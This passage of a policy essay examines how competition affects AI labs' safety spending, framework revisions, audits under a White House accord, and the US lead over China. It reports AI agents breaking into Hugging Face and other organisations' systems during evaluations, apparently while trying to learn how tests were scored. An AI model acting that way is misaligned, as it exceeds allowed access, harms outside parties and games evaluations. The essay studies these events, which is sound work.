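| Raises it | Following instructions, making fewer false claims | Customers notice the improvement |
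| Lowers it | Refusing dangerous requests, costly monitoring, long testing before release | Mainly law, liability, reputation or fear of an accident |
| Changes it little | Adding alignment data early in training, cheap screening | Little to lose, but often little to gain |

Public money is therefore hardest to justify for work that raises performance. It could achieve more by supporting safeguards that are too expensive for companies to adopt voluntarily, or research into making them cheaper. Ouyang and colleagues and *Alignment Pretraining* both argue that developers are more likely to use a safety method if it reduces performance only slightly.

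Safety work can also move between rows of the table. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell from substantial to small in about a year. Anthropic was paying for the extra computing power, so it already had a reason to reduce the amount needed. A subsidy would add more where no single lab would recover the cost of the research, or where labs have not yet adopted the safeguard.

### Delay and staff time

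Test scores and computing costs leave out much of what safety work costs a company. The 1% overhead of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, excludes the time spent building them and the more than 1,700 hours (about 42 weeks of full-time work for one person) spent trying to break them. *Alignment Pretraining* counts the difficulty of adding a method to a developer's existing training process as part of the tax, but a test of the finished model cannot measure that difficulty.

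Delay may matter more than any of these losses, since falling a month behind rivals reduces a lab's expected value by about 2.5% in Gan's race scenario.

Anthropic has acknowledged that this pressure affected its choice of safeguards. In a June 2026 statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. For some requests to Fable 5, it had instead used hidden safeguards, which it could release quickly and with few false alarms. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible.

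To measure how long safety work delays a release, a lab would have to record when the model was otherwise ready and how long the remaining safety work took. The time between the end of training and the release would overstate the delay, because a lab can test a model for safety while engineers prepare it for customers.

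## How AI companies have behaved under competition

When safety work threatens to delay a model, a lab has to choose between doing the work and releasing on schedule, and some of these decisions leave a public record. Labs publish their safety rules, so outsiders can see when a lab weakens them and what reason it gives. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

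In a safety framework, a lab publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it requires before releasing a model that has them. OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

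The case for letting OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to rivals is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever capable model refuses least, so if a rival's model gives that help freely, OpenAI's refusals prevent little. The argument fails when the danger comes from the model itself. If two companies each run a system with a 1% chance of escaping control, the second adds almost as much risk as the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out an adjustment in that case, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

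The clause could also lead several companies to weaken their safeguards. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 60% of attempts at misuse, while two others require theirs to stop 95%. If both of the stricter companies have a clause like OpenAI's, each may lower its requirement to just above 60%, although neither would have done so first.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already had a similar clause in 2024. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went further and dropped the company's 2023 promise to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its introduction argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are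 blazing ahead". According to *Time*, Anthropic now commits to a delay only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

That condition resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. It lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when the model predicts the most danger. If several labs had the same rule and each believed that another was ahead, none of them would have to stop.

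These revisions are the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the companies cited their rivals as a reason. However, Anthropic also gave other reasons, including that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its new policy makes a weaker promise but gives outsiders more information by requiring regular public reports on risk. A weaker promise that a company keeps may also protect people better than a strong one it would abandon under pressure, though Anthropic's original promise was never tested this way.

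Some companies have become more careful while competing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021 in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6%. She also describes a recent change among Chinese companies. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's decision is the most informative of these because the company gave up some capability as well as paying for a report. Thorbecke attributes the change to pressure from debates abroad and from Chinese officials, who have announced plans for AI legislation.

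### Warnings from staff

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Hyams, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, 2026). He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a responsible company can keep working on AI despite it. Amodei publicly called to "pace the frontier" in the same month.

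By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

People who resign over safety give up a well-paid job, which is a reason to believe they are sincere. They also know things about their employer that outsiders do not. But the news rarely covers employees who stay because they are satisfied with their company's safety work, so two resignations are not enough to tell how common the concern is. Thorbecke mentions reports that other employees at both companies worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

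Staff can also give a company a reason to be careful. If good researchers refuse to work for a company they consider reckless, it has to pay more to replace them or settle for worse ones. But their leaving could also make the company less safe, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have objected to the next shortcut.

Internal documents are better evidence than later statements because the people who wrote them did not yet know what would happen. On 29 September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before those models began breaking into outside systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes company emails, seen by the newspaper, in which executives called for faster testing of models. The testing then went ahead without adequate security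 checks. This is close to what models of an AI race predict, but a large company also receives many warnings about problems that never occur, and readers of the leaked emails cannot see those.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

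The agents did the damage during an evaluation, which counts as safety work. A company can therefore spend money on testing and still endanger outsiders if it rushes the tests or isolates them poorly. Counting hours of testing would have made OpenAI look more careful, regardless of the damage outside the company.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Competition may have pushed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to test new models before they could contain them, or such agents may be hard for anyone to contain, however much time they take. We can't use the number of reported cases to choose between these explanations or rank the companies, because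 a lab that searches its records more thoroughly will find more.

The harm to Hugging Face was an externality, and lawsuits can make OpenAI pay for some of it. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A legal advocacy group and a law firm had already filed a class action. They allege that the break-in violated a state computer fraud law, and according to Duball they argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the agents acted on their own.

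If courts accept that argument, a lab will have a stronger financial reason to contain its agents. How much stronger depends on what the precautions cost. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In Gan's race scenario, a lab that falls a month behind loses 2.5%, which at that valuation would be $35 billion, or more than $1 billion for each day of lasting delay. The scenario is not an estimate for OpenAI, but it suggests that a lawsuit would have to be enormous to make a lab accept a long delay. Most precautions cost far less than that. Better isolation of test systems, for example, need not delay the next model, and the threat of liability could plausibly justify the expense.

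In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Basu reports that the prospectus also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such warnings are weak evidence about a company's priorities, because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus to protect themselves in case investors later lose money and sue.

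OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This implies he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. The delay also cost OpenAI less than it would have most companies, because it was reportedly raising at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

### What customers and insurers reward

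Business customers could reward safety by choosing safer suppliers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told reporters that "safety is how trust is earned". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that executives who choose AI suppliers need to know who assessed a system, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. Neither gives figures, and both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Desai's company, Schellman, carries out such assessments.

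Figures on what customers want are scarce. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. The most common reason they gave for switching language models was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). This is some evidence that safety wins business, but the survey is two years old and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. "Security and safety" also includes protecting a customer's own data, which customers would want even if they didn't care about harm to others. Respondents could also have named safety as a reason without having acted on it.

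A better study would ask purchasing managers to choose between pairs of offers that differ in price, capability and the results of a safety audit. If they were equally likely to choose a model with a good audit and one that was 8% cheaper without a good audit but otherwise identical, the audit would be worth about 8% of the price to them. The researchers could also vary what the audit covered, because customers might pay for fewer data leaks but nothing for protection against the misuse of biology, and a single question about safety would not reveal this difference.

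The certificates on sale suggest that customers want some assurance. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA (the American accountants' association) and AIUC (a company that certifies and insures AI agents). It combines a standard audit of how a company protects its clients' data with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The two organisations presumably expect buyers, but the product deals mainly with failures that a business customer would notice.

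Insurance could also give companies a financial reason to be safer, if insurers charged careful companies less. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company whose insurer excludes the risk gets no discount for reducing it, though it must pay for any accident itself.

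### Asking for a limit on everyone

In most race models, each lab would accept a limit that also bound its rivals but would not slow down alone. Some companies have behaved as if this were true. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could slow development together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that these talks began before the alarm of September and grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modeled the idea on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

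The Trump administration described the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity. The request fits either motive, since labs would want permission to slow down together if they feared a catastrophe or if they wanted to spend less on research and keep their prices high.

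The terms of an agreement could help distinguish these motives. Labs worried mainly about danger should accept a deal that limits only the most dangerous research, leaves them competing on price and lets an outsider check compliance. If they insisted on an exemption that also covered prices or kept out new companies, Ferguson's suspicion would be much more plausible.

### The White House Accord

The administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

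- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

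The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. SpaceX is now listed among the companies in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that models are safe |
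| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards of its own in force for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for the board committee to have met and reviewed compliance |

The companies have to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The signatories accept in the text that laws may make sense later, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has also told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

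Gan expects companies to race as fast as before under the accord, but the accord could change how a company responds to a particular danger. Suppose a lab's engineers find a flaw that would cost $50 million to fix and has a 10% chance of harming outsiders. If the lab expected to pay $300 million in damages after an accident, its expected loss would be $30 million, and a lab interested only in profit would not fix the flaw. Now suppose an auditor has described the flaw in a report to the board. The victims' lawyers could use the report to show that the company knew, and the expected damages might rise to $600 million. The expected loss would then be $60 million, and the lab would fix the flaw.

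The same calculation gives a lab a reason to keep damaging findings out of the report. It could hire a lenient auditor or define the audit narrowly. Desai points out that the accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then approve them.

An audit could also help a careful lab win customers, but only if customers can see the results and judge how strict the auditor was. Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish their audits. If every signatory can announce that it passed, a strict audit brings in no more business than a lenient one, and it costs more. Published findings and clear standards for auditors would therefore help a careful company more than the accord's deadlines do.

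Because all six companies made the same promises, none of them should lose ground by keeping them, as a lab that made them alone might. This advantage lasts only as long as the others comply, and a company that cannot see its rivals' audits cannot check whether they do. The signatories might learn some of this at the regular meetings where they plan to agree on standards, although Gan notes that such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

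### Why these cases cannot settle cause and effect

Showing that competition made a lab less careful requires knowing what it would have done with weaker rivals. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they differ in their owners, products and founders' beliefs. If Anthropic published more about its risks than xAI, competition could not explain the difference, because both face much the same rivals.

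So much changed at once that the cause of any new safety practice is also hard to identify. In the second half of 2026 the labs dealt with break-ins by their own agents, resignations, lawsuits, new funding and pressure from the White House. If OpenAI tests its next model for longer, any of these could be the reason. The Chinese companies published their new safety reports while their government was preparing legislation and customers were reading about the American incidents.

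The companies also supply much of the evidence about themselves. A lab that weakens a safety rule has a reason to blame its rivals, since this sounds better than saying the rule was too burdensome, and one that wins customers has a reason to credit its safety work. Dated internal records would be more reliable. If labs repeatedly shortened their tests in the weeks after a rival announced a launch, but not at other times, that would be good evidence of competitive pressure.

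The accord won't provide a clean comparison either, because all the signatories have the same deadlines. A researcher could check whether safety practices improve less at Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, but both companies sell access to signatories' models, so the accord affects part of their business too.

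## Whether safety rules slow a country down

A safety law binds the companies in one country but not their foreign rivals. In the American debate the rival is nearly always China, so the damage a rule could do to the United States depends on how much it would shrink the American lead over China. A rule may also help the country, for instance by making models harder to steal or accidents less likely.

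### The positions in late 2026

President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" leaves little room for slowing down, since any delay for American companies gives China time. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and criticised Amodei's proposal for that reason. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 follows similar reasoning. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) writes that the plan seeks national advantage by developing and using AI quickly. The plan presents safety as a source of advantage mainly in one passage, on making the government a leader in testing frontier models for threats to national security.

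Amodei had long hoped that competition would make AI safer. Anthropic tried to show that a careful company could succeed and to get AI companies to compete on safety, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he no longer thinks this is enough. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and he wants companies to improve its capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026.

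Amodei believes that refusing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian governments, and he supports a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. His company, Anthropic, also wants to extend the American lead. In May 2026 it described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they have tightened China's access to chips and disrupted the distillation of American models, in which a lab trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. In the other, they have not done so, and China is close behind. Amodei and Trump therefore agree on the value of a lead but disagree about whether to give up some of it for safety.

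In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo (2026) argues for outcompeting China on the technology while working with it on the risks. The two aims can support each other. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would buy time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But the aims can also conflict, because limits on chip exports lengthen the lead but may make China less willing to agree to anything else. American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that a country that wants to slow down must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

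Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the country that built it might lose control of it.

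China's published plans contain safety measures too. Jackson reports that China's latest five-year plan includes a system for managing AI risks, and that its policy for spreading AI through the economy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Thorbecke found that Chinese companies have begun to publish more safety reports. Chinese experts have also debated whether their country can put safety first without losing to the United States.

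The European Union gives risk management a larger role than the United States or China does. But Jackson notes that the EU's approach doesn't aim at an advantage over other countries, and that China's plans don't present risk management as a source of advantage either. None of the three governments had built its strategy on the idea that safety could help it win. The United States has since added some checks on its companies through the voluntary White House Accord.

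### How far ahead the United States is

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), the writer Dan Wang estimated that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more". The gap in computing power looks much larger, but its size depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | American advantage |
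|---|---|
| Best models | 6 to 9 months |
| Total computing power | about 7 times |
| Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, against Huawei's site at Horinger | about 14 times |
| Computing power of the chips Nvidia produces against Huawei's | about 25 times |

Wang also supplied the figure for total computing power. The last two figures come from the research group Epoch AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two chipmakers, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares the two sites.

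Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's computing capacity by counting the cooling units in satellite images, working out how much electricity the computers could use, and estimating which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

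Comparing two sites is not enough to measure the gap between two countries, because China might spread its chips over many more buildings. But Cottier and Bye searched for other large sites in China and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They also cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At their conversion rate, that is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million. Chinese companies also have other chips, including Nvidia chips bought before the export controls or smuggled in later, which helps explain why the national gap is smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

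Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply.

### What the tests cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to calculate how much safety rules would slow the United States. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These measures mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons.

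Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, and Alexander estimated their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a lab to do the same work. He estimated that OpenAI's next major model would cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at the labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1%. He added another 1% for the rules he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

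Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If training costs an American lab 2% more, a fixed budget pays for a model about 9.8 times as big as China's instead of 10 times. If each tenfold difference is worth one to two years, higher training costs would shorten the lead as follows.

| Increase in training cost | Lead lost |
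|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 to 8 hours |
| 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 to 30 days |
| 50% | 2 to 4 months |

Chip exports have a much larger effect. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if it also allowed sales of advanced chips. By the same rule of thumb, a fall in the overall advantage from ten times to two would be equivalent to losing 8 to 17 months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Alexander calls some opponents of safety rules inconsistent for worrying about losing to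 China while supporting these exports.

The rule of thumb is rough, since it would turn Wang's sevenfold advantage into a lead of 10 to 20 months, about twice the lead he reports. One likely reason is that Chinese labs learn from American research and copy American models, so they need less computing power to follow than to lead. But even if the rules cost five times Alexander's upper figure, they would shorten the lead by only a few weeks.

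### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan agreed with much of this but thought that Alexander had measured the wrong thing. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a lab cannot keep safety work separate from its other work. Engineers have to wait for approvals and coordinate with more people, so they try fewer ideas. He gave the example of Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in the legal department. Krishnan believes they slow the company by far more than that percentage. Compliance work might also put off the young researchers whom labs compete to hire.

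Krishnan is right that fees are a poor measure of cost, but Alexander's figure of 1% already allows for delay and complexity, and Krishnan gives no measured figure of his own. To shorten the lead by two to four months through higher costs alone, rules would have to add about 50% to the cost of training, 25 times Alexander's upper estimate. Krishnan's case is stronger if a rule makes a lab wait, because a three-month wait shortens the lead by that much however cheap the tests are.

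A reader who knows many researchers replied to Krishnan that most of them want to build AI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic. If so, a lab with few safeguards has no great advantage in hiring.

Krishnan's second objection is that rules expand over time, as he says happened with financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander had expected outside audits to be among the next demands, and within about a year six companies had promised them in the White House Accord. Krishnan was right that the list of demands would get longer, although the companies agreed to the audits voluntarily and nobody yet knows what they will cost.

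However, governments imposed the rules in Krishnan's two examples after disasters. Alexander uses the response to 11 September to argue the opposite, that modest rules now could prevent a catastrophe and the much heavier rules that would follow it. The examples fit Alexander's argument better, because they show regulation growing quickly after a disaster and give little evidence about whether modest rules lead to strict ones without a disaster.

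They also disagree about which kind of rule matters. Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and applications. He thinks China accepts being a year or two behind on models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly reports that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most advanced model. The safety rules Alexander considered affect model developers, and he thinks the American position in models is already strong. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead requires schools, hospitals and other institutions to check every year whether the AI they use for decisions discriminates. Alexander considers such laws a greater threat to American competitiveness because a small business may avoid AI altogether to escape that work.

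Krishnan doubts that China will remain content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved large amounts of money quickly when it saw an opportunity. If the government decided that having the best model mattered most, a small delay at American labs would do more harm than it does now.

### How much delay the lead could absorb

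A slowdown would reduce the American lead gradually. The table shows how long the lead would last if American progress slowed by different amounts, assuming that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that Chinese labs continue at their present speed.

| Slowdown in American progress | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 to 7.5 years |
| 25% | 2 to 3 years |
| 50% | 12 to 18 months |
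| Complete pause | 6 to 9 months |

The United States could therefore accept a modest slowdown for several years, but if it halved its rate of progress, it would need China to cooperate within about a year. Amodei similarly wants to start pacing development now but would support a pause only if China paused too.

Chinese labs might not keep their present speed. If they progress partly by copying American models, they would also slow down once there was less to copy, and the lead would last longer. If they got many more chips, the lead would end sooner.

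The effect of a delay also depends on whether the lab can keep developing its next model in the meantime. Suppose the law requires three months of tests before each release. If the lab keeps developing its next model during the tests, each release comes three months late, but the delay doesn't grow, and three to six months of the lead remain. If the tests hold up the next model too, the lab loses another three months each time, and the lead is gone after two or three models. A rule that delays only release therefore sets a country back much less than one that delays training. But it also protects people less, because a lab can still use a dangerous model internally, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing.

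How much a few months matter depends on how AI develops. Krishnan lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make safe and how quickly China could catch up. Each has four possible levels, which makes 1,024 combinations. If AI starts improving itself and the first country to get there gains a permanent advantage, even a month could be decisive in a close race. If AI remains an ordinary technology, losing the race would leave the United States in roughly Europe's position, which he thinks would be bad but tolerable.

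Self-improving AI strengthens the case for caution as well as the case for speed, since losing control of such a system would also be permanent. A month of testing is worth it if the tests reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe by more than the delay increases the expected harm from a defeat. If a defeat would be half as bad as a catastrophe, and a month's delay raises the chance of defeat by 2 percentage points, the tests have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 point. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but a government has to make this comparison, and the dollar cost of the tests hardly affects it.

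### Trust, sales and adoption

Safety rules could also make a country more competitive if they led more people to use AI. The Federation of American Scientists points to Americans' low trust in AI and warns that unreliable systems could reduce beneficial uses of the technology. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market is "a way to scare away individual and institutional customers".

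Low trust hasn't kept the United States from leading in AI models, so any effect of low trust is more likely to appear in how widely people use them. The evidence on use is mixed. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Many businesses evidently adopt AI before they have good safeguards. But the survey left out companies that had not adopted AI, including any that stayed away because of safety concerns.

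A direct test would compare similar organisations under different rules. Suppose some American states required independent tests of the AI systems that hospitals buy, and others did not. If AI adoption then sped up more in hospitals covered by the rule than in the others, the gain in trust probably outweighed the added cost. Researchers would also have to check that enthusiasm for AI wasn't already higher in the states with the rule.

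Trust could affect exports in the same way, since a foreign hospital or bank may want proof that a model is safe. Companies that sell in the European Union already have to meet its rules. If the United States accepted the same tests, an American exporter would have little extra to do, but if it required different ones, the exporter would have to pay for both. This is a reason to make rules compatible, but it doesn't show that stricter rules win customers.

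### Protection against theft

A lead in models is worth less if a rival can steal them. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect their unreleased models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also argues that chips that report their location would make smuggling harder and help verify a future pause. Such measures could lengthen the American lead.

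Krishnan replies that labs already have a strong reason to guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on theft. His first point is right, but a lab bears only part of the loss if its weights are stolen. If China stole the best American model, it could catch up with every American lab, including those that had protected their own models well. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than is in the country's interest.

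A security rule can be worthwhile even if it only slightly lowers the chance of theft. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would erase a lead of seven and a half months, or about 228 days. A rule that delayed progress by a week would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that theft by about 3 percentage points. It would not prevent distillation, because a rival can train a model on another model's answers without having its weights.

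### Accidents and their costs

An accident could shrink a country's lead more than the rules that would have prevented it. Jason Matheny of RAND told Congress that a major AI accident in the United States could "dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. The comparison supports rules against large accidents, but smaller ones have not had this effect so far. The response to the break-in at Hugging Face has included lawsuits and a voluntary accord but no ban.

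Jackson argues that accidents would matter even if they never led to a ban. He expects frequent damaging incidents as businesses connect AI agents to already complicated systems. A country's gain from AI is then the benefit minus the cost of these incidents, added up over many years. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower costs from incidents eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

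How long this takes depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of $100 billion a year and the leader starts five years earlier. The table shows what happens if the follower's costs are 5% lower than the leader's.

| Leader's yearly cost from incidents | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Time the follower needs to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | 400 years |
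| $50 billion | $50 billion | $52.5 billion | 100 years |
| $96 billion | $4 billion | $8.8 billion | about 4 years |
| $102 billion | −$2 billion | $3.1 billion | already ahead when it starts |

A 5% advantage matters only if incidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth. Jackson considers the incidents so far relatively modest, which puts the current situation near the top of the table. Better risk management would save money today, but it would not decide who wins. It could matter much more if incidents began to spread between companies and countries.

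Jackson's argument also favours safety policies that address how organisations use AI and recover when it fails over those that address how developers build it. A power company that can disconnect a faulty AI agent within minutes has lower costs from incidents, and this doesn't require anyone to delay a model.

### When a national safety programme pays for itself

A government can also pay for safety research without restricting anyone. In March 2026 RAND published a study of a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study used break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Break-even analysis calculates how much a programme has to achieve to repay its cost, rather than predicting what it will achieve.

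Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and its only benefit is to make one kind of accident less likely. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the programme breaks even by lowering its chance by 1 percentage point. If it would cost $100 billion, the programme has to lower the chance by 10 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance was only 5% to begin with.

Greater trust could repay the cost too. If AI adds $400 billion a year to the economy, the programme would break even if greater trust raised that amount by 2.5% for one year. But if the programme took researchers away from other work and delayed those benefits by a week, the delay would cost the country another $7.7 billion, and the increase needed to break even would nearly double.

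Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year. A $10 billion programme would cost about 1.5% of that, so a country could afford it without giving up much of its lead in computing power. It is harder to judge whether the programme would lower the chance of a large accident by even one percentage point, because there have been no such accidents to base an estimate on.

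## How inducement prizes work, and their record in other fields

A government can pay for research in advance through grants, which are called push funding, or pay for results through prizes, which are called pull funding. Safety prizes are inducement prizes, whose goal the sponsor announces beforehand. Economists have not agreed on when an inducement prize is generally better than a grant or a patent, and they have rarely measured what prizes achieve. The best evidence comes from farm machinery and vaccines rather than AI safety contests.

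### When a prize beats a grant or a patent

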